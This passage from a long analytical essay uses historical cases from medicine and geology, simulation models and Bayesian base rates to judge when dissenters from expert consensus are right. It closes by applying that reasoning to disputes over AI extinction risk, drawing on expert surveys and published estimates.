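The shape of the network also matters. At a k of 0.1, a ring reached the better option in 87% of runs, while a wheel, which is a ring with one extra agent connected to everybody, reached it in 57%. Where the two options meet on a ring, an agent has one neighbour favouring each, so the pressures cancel and the agent chooses based on the evidence. The agent at the centre of a wheel has the most influence and is also under the most pressure.

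The direction of the effect is much more robust than Zollman's result. Weatherall and O'Connor found that conformity led to worse choices at almost every setting they tried, although it did less damage when one option was far better than the other. However, they found that conformity can help in fully connected groups whose members sometimes ignore their neighbours and experiment, because it helps minority beliefs last longer.

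Conformity less clearly explains the paper's opening case, Semmelweis. The paper repeats the familiar story that his colleagues took offence. A distinctive result of its model is that people can privately believe in the better option and still not use it. The paper gives a good example in Charles Maitland, physician to Lady Mary Wortley Montagu, who brought variolation from Turkey to England in the early eighteenth century. Maitland knew that this deliberate mild infection protected against smallpox, but he was reluctant to perform it in front of other English physicians.

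Braun kept up the handwashing but argued against Semmelweis's theory in print. Other critics published objections about chance and the definition of disease. The best evidence for conformity as an explanation is Späth's exaggerated remark that his colleagues privately agreed with Semmelweis.

In an earlier version of the paper, Weatherall and O'Connor (2018) accept that other causes could produce the same behaviour. Doctors may have already been almost certain that handwashing could not work, or they may have distrusted Semmelweis's figures because they thought he was a quack. Each possibility calls for a different remedy.

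*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017), an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, models distrust among agents who share all their results and want only the truth. The agents treat results as less certain when they come from someone whose beliefs are far from their own. Such groups can split permanently into two camps, and their beliefs are typically less accurate as a result. The paper's example is the dispute over whether Lyme disease, a bacterial infection spread by ticks, persists after a short course of antibiotics. Most physicians think it does not, and cite randomised trials in which longer courses brought no benefit. The doctors who prescribe longer courses think commercial interests have biased this research, and their opponents regard them as quacks.

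### Looking for a historical example

The ulcer case mattered to philosophers because it seemed to show Zollman's mechanism at work in a real science. According to Radomski and colleagues, a suitable example must meet two conditions. Scientists must have pursued the better hypothesis and then dropped it, and they must have dropped it mainly because misleading results spread widely, rather than because of dogma or bias. The best-known hypotheses that scientists dropped or ignored too early are Mendel's genetics, continental drift and the bacterial theory of ulcers. Only the ulcer case appeared to meet the second condition, and it fails as an example if researchers had lost interest in bacteria before Palmer published.

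Radomski and colleagues also think the mechanism is unlikely to be common, because a flawed result that reaches everyone also reaches the people who could find the flaw, and a disputed hypothesis usually leaves a controversy behind. This is reasonable, but it assumes that enough people still care about the hypothesis to read closely, and apparently nobody read Palmer that closely.

No other case in the table can serve as a replacement. Banks before 2007 all relied on the same few calm years, and less contact between them would not have helped, because even banks that never spoke to each other would have looked at those years. In that respect the years look rather like a run of misleading results that everyone has seen. Continental drift partly illustrates the benefits of isolation, because South African geologists kept working on it while most Americans ignored it. But the evidence that settled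 the question came from rock magnetism and the sea floor, not from this isolated group.

Defenders of the model can answer that it was never meant to explain a particular episode. Radomski and colleagues accept that a simulation can prove that something is possible, and that a mechanism may be real even if other causes usually hide it. Rosenstock and colleagues similarly treat such models as showing what might happen in a real community, and think they deserve further study when their results survive changes in the assumptions. Frey and Šešelja are stricter, arguing in *What Is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models* that thorough robustness tests could make the models more informative, but that calling the results mere possibilities does not.

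The defence is sound within its limits, but it gives little help to someone judging a dispute. Applying Bayes' rule requires an estimate of how often experts reject true claims, and a proof that haste *can* mislead a field does not provide one. The models also do not show that scientists should talk less. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, point out that anything that keeps scientists pursuing rival theories can also delay agreement on a successful one. On a maternity ward, that delay would have led to more deaths.

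### Agents with two theories

In the models so far, agents choose between two actions. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) instead gives each agent two complete theories. An agent has beliefs about what each theory predicts and a separate degree of support for each. In the paper's example, the old theory is that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, so they should lose mass, and the newer one is that they take up oxygen, so they should gain mass.

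Sixteen agents first observed a loss of mass, then a gain from round 80 onward. They did not change their minds at once, because the new observations had to outweigh the earlier support for phlogiston. Each agent went through a period of doubt before becoming confident in oxygen. Agents that could hold only one model adjusted their estimates, with no sign that their explanation had changed.

Another experiment is closer to the history of continental drift. Eight agents observed only how much gas a burning object absorbed, and eight others observed only the change in its mass. The phlogiston and oxygen theories initially predicted the same gas absorption, so they differed mainly over the mass. When the agents told each other only what each theory predicted, the gas observers settled on phlogiston and the mass observers on oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they supported each theory,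 both groups settled on oxygen.

Geologists in South Africa and North America, who knew different rocks, were in a similar position in the 1920s. The resemblance is only suggestive, since Hallgren and colleagues deliberately simplified even the debate about burning. Sharing support is also not always a good idea, because the agents in effect average their support with their neighbours', so a confident group with misleading evidence would pull the others towards the wrong theory.

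### What an insider could have noticed

A mechanism of expert error is useful in a live dispute only if people can recognise its signs before they know who is right. Premature abandonment does leave a sign, because nobody publishes on the hypothesis any more. In 1953 a librarian could have counted how few papers on the causes of ulcers mentioned bacteria. But papers on Turck's gut bacterium and Rosenow's streptococci were just as scarce, and researchers had been right to drop those hypotheses. A lack of recent papers shows that a consensus rests on old evidence, which is a good reason to fund a few new studies but a poor reason to believe the neglected hypothesis.

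Conformity would be more useful for predicting experts' errors if anyone could measure it in a real profession. In Weatherall and O'Connor's simulations, a group with almost no wish to conform was 24 times as likely to settle on the better option as on the worse one (96% against 4%). By Bayes' rule, an onlooker should multiply the odds that an option is better by 24 when such a group settles on it. Under strong pressure to conform, the factor is only 1.25 (55% against 44%), so the group's verdict is almost no evidence. These numbers hold only for one set of assumptions.

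An insider can sometimes tell whether colleagues speak differently in private, as Späth believed his did. An anonymous ballot of obstetricians in 1864 would have tested this. Finance offered better evidence of conformity, because anyone could check Rajan's point about managers who copy each other against how funds hired and paid them. The evidence from ulcer researchers suggested they were not just conforming, since several people who scoffed at Marshall went on to test his claim.

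Distrust between camps is easy to see, as in the dispute over Lyme disease, but both sides show it, so we can't use it to tell which side is right. It is even harder to establish whether the best scientists have the most influence. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) describes a simulation that measures this by correlating each scientist's influence with how well her theory performs. This is possible because the simulation's designers built the world that the theories describe, whereas real scientists would need to know the answer to the question they are studying before they could make the same measurement.

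Of the mechanisms here, partial evidence has the best record of being named in advance, because Wegener described it in print decades before he was vindicated. It also suggests a test: whether people who have seen different evidence hold different views. Geologists clearly did, but that could not settle the matter, because the South Africans might also have been conforming to each other. A sceptic who went to see the evidence for himself would have been a fairer test, although Tuzo Wilson took nine years to change his mind after his visit.

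## How well a theory of expert error separates right dissenters from wrong ones

People still tell the stories of Semmelweis, Wegener, Marshall and the critics of the banks' models because these dissenters were all largely right. Hardly anyone remembers Turck or Rosenow, who also blamed ulcers on bacteria but picked the wrong ones. People remember the dissenters who were right and mostly forget those who were wrong, which is a *selection effect*.

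By Bayes' rule, the strength of any sign that a dissenter is right depends on how much more often it occurs among dissenters who are right than among those who are wrong. If every dissenter, right or wrong, accused the experts of dogma, the accusation would not help identify the ones who were right. A collection of successes shows only how often a sign occurs among dissenters who were right. In all four cases, someone named a specific fault in the experts' reasoning before the matter was settled, but this is much weaker evidence if people who are wrong can usually name one as well.

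The selection effect also hides some people who were right. If nobody tests a true claim, it is hard to tell from a false one, and its author may be forgotten along with the cranks, as nearly happened to the Greek doctor John Lykoudis.

### Two doctors who asked for a trial

Lykoudis had suffered from an ulcer since 1951. According to Berche (2021), *John Lykoudis, un pionnier oublié de la découverte de l’origine infectieuse*, he took antibiotics during a bleeding attack in 1958 and his symptoms disappeared. He concluded that infection causes ulcers, tried combinations of drugs on his patients, and in 1961 patented a pill containing streptomycin, other antibacterial drugs and vitamin A. By his death he had reportedly treated about 30,000 people. The *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected his article in 1966, and the Greek authorities would not approve the pill. Drug companies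 also turned it down, partly because it contained old drugs that any competitor could copy.

In August 1967 Lykoudis asked the Greek health minister for a trial in a state hospital. Eminent professors would give 50 ulcer patients the usual treatment and another 50 his pill. He wrote that he could understand a refusal to approve the pill but not a refusal to test it. The government refused. In November 1968 a disciplinary committee of the Athens Medical Association fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980, two years before Marshall and Warren grew Helicobacter pylori.

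Kimball Atwood, writing for Science-Based Medicine, compares Lykoudis with Nicholas Gonzalez, an American doctor who treated cancer with pancreatic enzymes, supplements, special diets and coffee enemas. Gonzalez relied on patients' testimonials and on case reports he had chosen himself. He said his regimen was not toxic, treated some people free of charge, had trouble with regulators, found politicians to defend him and spent years asking for a proper trial. Nearly all of this was also true of Lykoudis. David Gorski, a cancer surgeon who took up the comparison on the same site, quotes a colleague who called Lykoudis's behaviour "indistinguishable" from that of quacks.

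Gonzalez's treatment was tested in a trial after early results that had looked impressive. According to *Proteolytic enzymes for pancreatic cancer*, patients in a pilot group had a median survival of 17 months, compared with the usual 17 to 22 weeks for inoperable pancreatic cancer. The article also called him one of the few ethical practitioners of alternative cancer treatments, because he was willing to have his treatment tested. A reader who judged dissenters by their willingness to be tested would therefore have rated him highly.

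In 1998 the US National Cancer Institute sponsored a randomised trial of the regimen against chemotherapy. Most patients refused random assignment, so from 2001 the researchers let them choose their treatment. *Pancreatic proteolytic enzyme therapy compared with gemcitabine-based chemotherapy* (Chabot, Tsai, Fine and colleagues, 2010) reported the results for 55 patients.

| | Chemotherapy | Enzyme regimen |
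|---|---|---|
| Patients | 23 | 32 |
| Median survival | 14.0 months | 4.3 months |
| Alive after one year | 56% | 16% |

Patients on chemotherapy also had a better quality of life. Because patients chose their treatment, those who picked chemotherapy may have been healthier, although the groups did not differ significantly in anything the researchers measured at the start. The chemotherapy group's survival of 14 months is also far above the usual figure, which suggests that the comparison may overstate the benefit of chemotherapy. But the case against the enzymes does not depend on the comparison, because the enzyme group's median survival of 4.3 months, or about 19 weeks, is ordinary for this cancer and far below the pilot group's 17 months.

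Gonzalez and his supporters complained that some patients could not eat enough to follow the regimen, that some had enrolled too late, and that the trial had ended before it reached its planned size. *Gonzalez Regiment Trial*, a 2012 reply from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), confirms that the researchers had not properly obtained or recorded consent from 40 of 62 people before research activities began, and that two patients had enrolled too late. However, the researchers left late enrolments out of their analysis, and they stopped early because the difference in survival had met a rule set by an independent committee. NIH was not neutral, since it had helped pay for the trial, but the consent failures would not have affected how long patients lived. The complaint about eating is stronger, but pancreatic cancer commonly takes away people's appetite, so a regimen that works only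 for those who eat well would help few of them.

An outsider in 1967 probably had little reason to think Lykoudis was more likely to be right. Atwood thinks Lykoudis's main weakness was that he never saw, grew or showed anyone the bacteria. When officials asked which germ he was treating, he suggested various known ones without making a strong case for any. Atwood argues that doctors ought to identify a germ before they treat it with drugs, and recalls the early twentieth-century psychiatrists who believed that bacteria caused insanity and removed their patients' teeth, tonsils and colons. It is therefore sensible to ask dissenters like Lykoudis to identify the organism. That test would have distinguished Marshall from Lykoudis, but not Lykoudis from Gonzalez, since neither had identified one.

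Plausibility would have been a better guide. Antibiotics kill bacteria, and Freedberg and Barron had reported bacteria in human stomachs in 1940, while nobody had good evidence that swallowed enzymes dissolve tumours. But a reader had to know the 1940 paper to see the difference. Most doctors believed nothing could live in stomach acid, and they would have found both men's ideas far-fetched.

The surest way to tell right dissenters from wrong ones was to run the trials they asked for. Gorski doubts that Lykoudis had enough preliminary evidence by today's standards. But he explains that doctors in the 1960s could have tested the pill without an endoscope, by using X-rays to find ulcers before treatment and check for healing afterwards. A hundred patients, split into two equal groups, would probably have been enough. In Marshall's trial, ulcers came back within a year in 84% of patients who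 were still infected and 21% of those who were not. If the pill had cleared the infection in only half of the patients who took it, about 26 of 50 would have relapsed, compared with 42 of 50 on the usual treatment. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in only about one in a thousand trials.

Such a policy has drawbacks. Gonzalez's trial took seven years to reach a result, and 32 people chose a regimen that apparently did not help them live longer. Nobody knows how well Lykoudis's pill worked, because his surviving notes do not record what happened to each patient. His biographers believe it was effective because the discovery of the bacterium makes that plausible, his patients vouched for it, and people came from all over Greece to get it. Of these reasons, only the testimony and the crowds were available in 1967, and Gonzalez could offer testimony too. Lykoudis also recommended the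 pill for colitis, which Marshall's discovery does not support.

### Duesberg and Pauling

Lykoudis had no academic standing, which makes it easier to understand why he was rejected. Peter Duesberg and Linus Pauling, by contrast, were among the most distinguished scientists of their generations. Both were wrong, though each explained in detail why the experts disagreed with him.

Duesberg, a virologist at Berkeley, was an authority on retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. From 1987 he argued that HIV is harmless and does not cause AIDS. He came to blame AIDS in rich countries on recreational drugs and on AZT, the first drug against HIV, and AIDS in Africa on malnutrition and old diseases relabeled as AIDS. He explained the experts' error partly in general terms, saying that virologists who had failed to find viruses behind most human cancers needed another disease to work on. But he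 also pointed to a specific fault in the definition of AIDS. Doctors counted several older diseases, such as tuberculosis outside the lungs, as AIDS only if the patient also had HIV. He argued that this partly explained the close match between HIV and AIDS.

He was right about the definition, but researchers could test whether that mattered by counting something that did not depend on the definition, such as deaths. In 1995 Sarah Darby and colleagues published death rates for British men with haemophilia, many of whom had caught HIV from contaminated clotting products. Among men with severe haemophilia, about 8 in 1,000 died each year before 1985. The rate stayed at 8 among those without HIV but rose to 81 among those with it by the early 1990s. Both groups had severe haemophilia, so the disease itself could not explain the difference.

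Other researchers tested the claim that recreational drugs caused AIDS. Martin Schechter and colleagues followed 715 gay men in Vancouver for several years and reported in 1993 that 136 had developed AIDS. All 136 were among the 365 men with HIV, although many of the men without it had used the same drugs. In 1996, doctors began to combine several antiviral drugs, and the American death rate from HIV fell by nearly half in a year.

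By that time few scientists supported Duesberg's view, but it still had political influence. In 2000 President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa put him on an advisory panel, and the government delayed the use of HIV drugs. Researchers at Harvard later estimated that the delay had caused more than 330,000 deaths.

Pauling had won two Nobel prizes, for chemistry and for peace, before he took up vitamin C. In 1976 he and the Scottish surgeon Ewan Cameron reported that 100 patients with terminal cancer who received about 10 grams of vitamin C a day survived on average more than four times as long as 1,000 similar patients chosen from hospital records. Pauling thought doctors had missed this because they regarded vitamins only as a cure for deficiency and so never tried large doses. Vitamin C also could not be patented by any company.

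The Mayo Clinic then gave vitamin C or a placebo to patients at random and in 1979 reported no benefit. Pauling replied that nearly all the Mayo patients had already had chemotherapy, which damages the immune system that the vitamin was supposed to strengthen. Few of Cameron's patients had had chemotherapy. Pauling's objection was excellent because the fault was specific, real, relevant to his theory and easy to correct. The clinic ran a second trial on 100 patients with advanced bowel cancer who had never had chemotherapy, and reported in 1985 that vitamin C had again made no difference.

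Pauling now objected that the patients had stopped taking the vitamin too soon. There is nothing disreputable about raising a new objection when an old one fails, and Peterson's objection about bismuth improved the research on ulcers. But each failed objection should make the next one less convincing. (Injections produce much higher levels of vitamin C in the blood than tablets, so some researchers still study them. That does not rescue the claim for tablets, which is what the Mayo Clinic tested.)

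The experts' critics found real defects in the definition of AIDS, the first Mayo trial and the trial of Gonzalez's regimen, but none of these changed the conclusion. Judging a specific fault therefore requires correcting it and checking whether the experts' result still holds. A silver stain would very probably have turned hundreds of Palmer's negative samples positive, whereas removing chemotherapy from the vitamin C trial did not change the result.

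### An error theory about Marshall's success

In May 2026, Dong made the same kind of argument against the former dissenters. In *Reconceptualizing peptic ulcers as a psychosomatic disorder*, Dong (2026) argues that *H. pylori* does not cause ulcers and that medicine has been mistaken for forty years. According to Dong, stress and other psychological factors cause duodenal ulcers by raising acid production, and gastric ulcers by forming small nodes of dead tissue inside the stomach wall, while the bacterium only makes the ulcers worse. Dong acknowledges that the nodes are hypothetical.

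Dong argues that the experts mistook an association for a cause. They never rigorously applied the nine considerations for judging causation that the statistician Austin Bradford Hill proposed in 1965, and they ignored colleagues who warned them. In this account, later researchers took the bacterium's role for granted and cited one another until the repeated claim looked like evidence. Dong's explanation could describe almost any consensus, including a correct one.

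In one criticism, Dong identifies a specific fault and illustrates it with invented numbers. Suppose 100 people carry the bacterium and 100 do not, and 20 in each group have ulcers, so the infection causes none of the ulcers. If the infection makes symptoms worse, perhaps 15 of the infected ulcer patients will see a doctor but only 5 of the uninfected ones. Doctors will then find the bacterium in 75% of their ulcer patients, although only half the population has it.

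That bias is possible, and researchers could measure it by examining a random sample of people with and without symptoms. It would weaken the early evidence from Perth, but it cannot explain why adding antibiotics prevented most relapses in the Austrian trial, where everyone was already a patient. Dong replies that antibiotics remove one of several things that corrode the stomach, and that about 20% of ulcers return even when the bacterium is gone.

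At this point the disagreement is largely about the word "cause". Dong objects that a sole and necessary cause should account for nearly all relapses, but gastroenterologists do not claim that the bacterium is the sole cause of ulcers, since they know that painkillers cause many of them. Reviewers could fairly make that kind of objection to Semmelweis, who did insist on a single cause for every case of childbed fever. Dong also demands that a theory of ulcers explain all 81 observations on a list, including the seasonal pattern of ulcers. No one requires that much of the link between smoking and lung cancer.

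The paper accepts the treatment and calls antibiotics "indispensable" for infected patients. In 2017 the American College of Gastroenterology advised doctors to test everyone with an active ulcer for the bacterium and treat those who have it. Its 2024 guideline recommends 14 days of bismuth, two antibiotics and an acid-suppressing drug as the usual first treatment.

Dong and Marshall both describe a neglected fault in the accepted evidence and patients whose ulcers keep coming back, so someone who looked only at the form of the argument could mistake Dong for another Marshall. But several independent trials now support the accepted view, whereas in 1983 no trials had addressed the question.

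### How often dissenters are right

Even a good test of dissenters has to start from a *base rate*, the share of rejected claims that turn out to be true. Nobody has a list of all rejected claims from which to calculate it. The available collections were made for other purposes, and each lacks something essential to the calculation.

The sociologist Bernard Barber published the best-known collection of resisted discoveries in *Science* in 1961. He argued that scholars had studied religious and political resistance to science but neglected resistance by scientists themselves, which he attributed to their existing theories, their ideas about method, differences in professional standing, and narrow specialisation. One of his examples was Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, which scientists neglected for over thirty years. Barber's cases show that experts can resist true claims for identifiable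 reasons. They don't show how often dissenters are right, because he collected discoveries that scientists had since accepted, which makes the success rate among his cases 100%.

Atwood offers a much smaller sample that does include failures. As a medical student in the 1970s, he would have bet that sarcoidosis, Crohn's disease and rheumatoid arthritis would all turn out to be infections. More than thirty years later, researchers had far better ways to detect microbes and had found the ones that cause several other diseases, but had found none that cause these three. One doctor's memory is weaker evidence than a survey, but it is a reminder that infection, the explanation that vindicated Marshall, has often failed for other diseases.

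Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), examined a larger collection of warnings of danger, 88 cases in which critics had accused governments of regulating a risk that was not real. They agreed with the critics on only four: saccharin, food irradiation, the American swine flu campaign of 1976, and the crop disease southern corn leaf blight. In about a third of the cases they found a real risk, and in another third the evidence was still uncertain. In most of the others, either nobody had regulated the risk or the critics had overlooked another danger.

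Hansen and Tickner counted only 4 of 88 alarms, or about 5%, as false, but this figure does not show how often dissenters are wrong. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and scientists were at least 67% confident that the risk did not exist. They therefore left out the famous claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Large studies found no such link, but health agencies had never restricted the vaccine. The rule is reasonable for judging regulators, but it can't be used to judge dissenters, because regulators are most likely to ignore the worst alarms.

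Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also criticized the study where the count first appeared, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. He thought its criteria were questionable and objected that it labelled very uncertain risks as "real". Excluding every uncertain or unregulated case leaves roughly 29 real risks and four false alarms, so about 12% of the settled cases were false alarms. Even that figure depends on which cases the critics happened to complain about.

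Not all the alarms were dissents, either. In 1976 a new flu virus infected soldiers at an army base in New Jersey, and the government's own advisers recommended vaccinating the whole population. One committee member suggested storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The government vaccinated about 40 million people, and the epidemic never came. The experts were wrong, and the lone doubter had the better plan. The study does show that people who compile lists of false alarms are often mistaken about them, so it is worth checking such a list before using it to dismiss a new warning.

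The philosopher Peter Vickers asked how often a firm scientific consensus is overturned. In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) counts a claim as secure if the relevant scientific community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. He argues that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. In *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, he gives two examples of views that were later overturned: the belief that the Sun goes round the Earth and the opposition to continental drift. He replies that such views never met the standard.

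Vickers is probably right about continental drift. Branch (2024), in a review of Vickers's *Identifying Future-Proof Science*, finds his analysis of that case illuminating. The belief that continents never move had neither 95% support nor a diverse enough community behind it, which fits the open disagreement in Europe and South Africa. Classical physics is a harder case, since nineteenth-century physicists were very confident in ideas that Einstein and others later overturned. Vickers replies that about 99% of those physicists were men, so their community was not diverse. Branch points out that the standard requires diverse *perspectives*, which Vickers never defines, and that leaving the term undefined makes it easy to explain away counterexamples.

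An unbroken record is also compatible with a small risk of error. Suppose 100 independent claims had met the standard long ago and all had survived. If each had a 3% chance of being overturned, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures (0.97¹⁰⁰). Vickers's work is good evidence that a dissenter who rejects an overwhelming and varied consensus is very unlikely to be right. It has little bearing on the much more common disputes in which a majority of experts merely think a claim improbable. We also cannot tell whether the belief in a sterile stomach would have met the standard in 1980, because nobody surveyed gastroenterologists.

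### A thousand dissents

The real rates are unknown, so we can only examine how the answer depends on them, using invented rates. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 dissents from expert opinion are right, and that 80% of the right dissenters and 60% of the wrong ones offer an error theory. Suppose also that others look for a specific fault in the experts' evidence and confirm a fault in 50% of the right cases and 5% of the wrong ones. The last row of the table also assumes that correcting the confirmed fault overturns the experts' result in 80% of the right cases and 10% of the wrong ones.

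| What the reader knows | Right dissents | Wrong dissents | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that someone dissents | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| The dissenter offers an error theory | 16 | 588 | 2.6% |
| Others have confirmed a specific fault | 10 | 49 | 17% |
| Correcting the fault overturns the experts' result | 8 | 5 | 62% |

Offering a theory of why the experts erred barely changes the odds that a dissenter is right, because most dissenters can think of one. A confirmed fault multiplies those odds by ten, but about five in six dissenters who identify one are still wrong, including Pauling and Duesberg. The jump in the last row comes largely from evidence about the scientific question itself, because correcting the fault in effect means repeating the experts' work.

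The starting rate matters just as much. If 100 of the 1,000 dissents were right, a confirmed fault would raise the chance that a dissent is right from 10% to about 53%. If only two were right, as might happen where experts are nearly unanimous, it would raise the chance from 0.2% to about 2%. The 50% figure for right dissenters may also be too high, because historians search much harder for faults in evidence they know led to a mistake.

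Half of the right dissenters in the example cannot point to a confirmed fault. Lykoudis would be one of them, because he could not say what was wrong with the evidence for acid. Missing him is an acceptable error for someone deciding what to believe, since believing everyone like him would mean believing hundreds of people who are wrong. Someone deciding which ideas to test faces a different tradeoff. Testing all 59 dissents with a confirmed fault would find ten true claims, which is well worth doing if each test needs only a hundred patients and a year or two.

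## What the cases imply for judging dissent about AI risk

A trial with a hundred patients could have shown whether Lykoudis's pill worked, but nobody can run a trial to find out whether advanced AI will kill everyone. It also isn't obvious who the dissenters are, since someone who warned of an AI catastrophe in 2010 and someone who dismisses the danger in 2026 can both claim to be defying the experts.

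### Who dissents from whom

The worry goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to make itself smarter would soon far surpass human intelligence. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues later warned in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that such an "intelligence explosion" could end in catastrophe. Most specialists paid little attention. Müller and Bostrom (2016) wrote in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that some people were concerned about these issues, but that elsewhere they were "ignored or considered science fiction".

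Braun and Jeffreys had studied the claims they opposed and gave reasons, so their opposition was evidence against those claims. A specialist who ignores an argument without ever having looked at it provides hardly any evidence against it. The early indifference to AI risk was therefore much weaker evidence against the idea than the rejection of Semmelweis was against his.

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused them of gambling with humanity's future. His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% (Los Angeles Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and a pioneer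 of the methods behind today's systems, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" in an interview (reported in International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). Paul Christiano, another well-known researcher, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control in the very near term (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Hinton also co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, so Good's idea is no longer confined to outsiders.

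Other prominent researchers disagree. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks that people exaggerate the risk of an AI takeover and that centralised control of AI is the bigger danger, according to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026). Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said in Broad and Metz's *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to* that "we are very far away" from such a danger and that he would worry more about an escaped virus. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, leaving time to correct mistakes. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of large language models, has called extinction unlikely but worries about lesser disasters.

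By late 2026, then, someone who merely takes the risk seriously is not a dissenter in the way Semmelweis was. Yudkowsky may still be one, because he and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further. Soares considers everyone's death "the most likely outcome".

### What the surveys show

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to its *FAQ*. The table's 2023 figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), and its December 2024 figures come from Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. The Forecasting Research Institute, which questions a standing panel of experts and skilled forecasters, published *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a study from the Massachusetts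 Institute of Technology (MIT). The Romanian site Playtech reports the newest survey, by the publication Cybernews, in *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

| Survey | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,321 AI researchers | Chance of extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI Impacts, December 2024 | AI researchers | Chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment | Lower quartile 1%, median 10%, upper quartile 25% |
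| MIT, late 2025 | 272 experts | Chance that each of 24 risks causes a catastrophe by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of them |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May 2026 | Expert panel | AI's overall effect on the US over 20 years | 57.5% expect it to be positive |
| Cybernews, October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Could a self-improving system be a major risk to humanity within five years? | 30.4% very plausible, 33.3% somewhat, 7.8% not at all |

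About three-quarters of researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or more, and about a quarter put it at 25% or more. Someone who thinks the chance is well below 1% is therefore in a minority, as is someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not. Most respondents agree that the risk is not negligible, so Hanania slightly overstates the disagreement when he concludes that the field "can't agree on anything". But no estimate of the size of the risk comes close to the 95% agreement that Vickers requires for a secure scientific claim.

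If the experts are split, their opinion changes the odds much less than a consensus would, so an error theory has less to undo, whichever side uses it. The first-order arguments about AI risk therefore matter more than such arguments did for a layperson who faced a united profession.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that surveys asking for the probability of extinction suggest the idea to respondents. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a secondhand account of a survey from University College London, says that researchers who were asked an open question about their worries mostly named misinformation, job losses and surveillance. The two kinds of survey can both be right, since a person can give extinction a 5% chance and still name misinformation first because it is already happening. Wording does affect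 the numbers, though. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

Optimism about AI also does not rule out worry. In the same survey, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Almost half of the Cybernews respondents also expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. That survey has a sampling error of about ten percentage points either way, and "major risk" need not mean extinction. The MIT study is similarly easy to misread, because it counted losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, and a single hurricane can cost that much.

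Survey estimates also depend on who answers. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median estimate before the discussion was about 50%, ten times that of the researchers in 2023, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend. Even a representative sample of AI researchers would not quite be a sample of experts on extinction, which depends on biology, politics and military security as well as software. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the survey question and warns that their answers probably echo published polls. If a survey, a newspaper and a chatbot all give a figure of 10%, it may come from a single source.

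### "Warnings" and the failed alarms

Clarke and Eddy, two former American national security officials, have already connected the 2008 banking crisis to the AI debate. Their book *Warnings* (2017) is about people who foresaw disasters but were ignored, whom they call Cassandras after the prophet in Greek myth. One of these people predicted the near-collapse of Citigroup, and Clarke and Eddy ask whether Yudkowsky is another Cassandra.

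The book proposes about two dozen marks that help to identify a warning worth hearing, covering the warning itself, the person who gives it, the decision-makers and the critics. For example, the disaster may never have happened before, the person who gives the warning may be a proven expert who relies on data but has an off-putting personality, and the critics may have a professional stake in the matter. Another mark is "satisficing", or settling for a response that is just good enough. Clarke and Eddy apply that label to waiting to see how AI develops, because Yudkowsky told them that it will be too late to act by the time anybody knows when superintelligence will arrive.

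Many of these marks are general explanations of why people ignore warnings, and they fit people who were wrong just as well. Duesberg, for example, was a proven expert who cited data, and his critics had built careers on HIV. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blogger who picks shares for a living, applied the marks to the warnings about Bernard Madoff, whose investment fund was a huge fraud. These warnings were correct, but they scored as a fairly low priority. He got "a firm 'maybe'" both for al-Qaeda's plans to attack the United States and for the dangers of "dihydrogen monoxide", a joke name for water. On Citigroup, he says that thousands of equally competent people issue warnings about companies and that the good ones look too much like the bad ones. His scoring is one reader's judgement, but if the marks cannot separate real dangers from false ones, they are not much help in judging warnings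 about AI.

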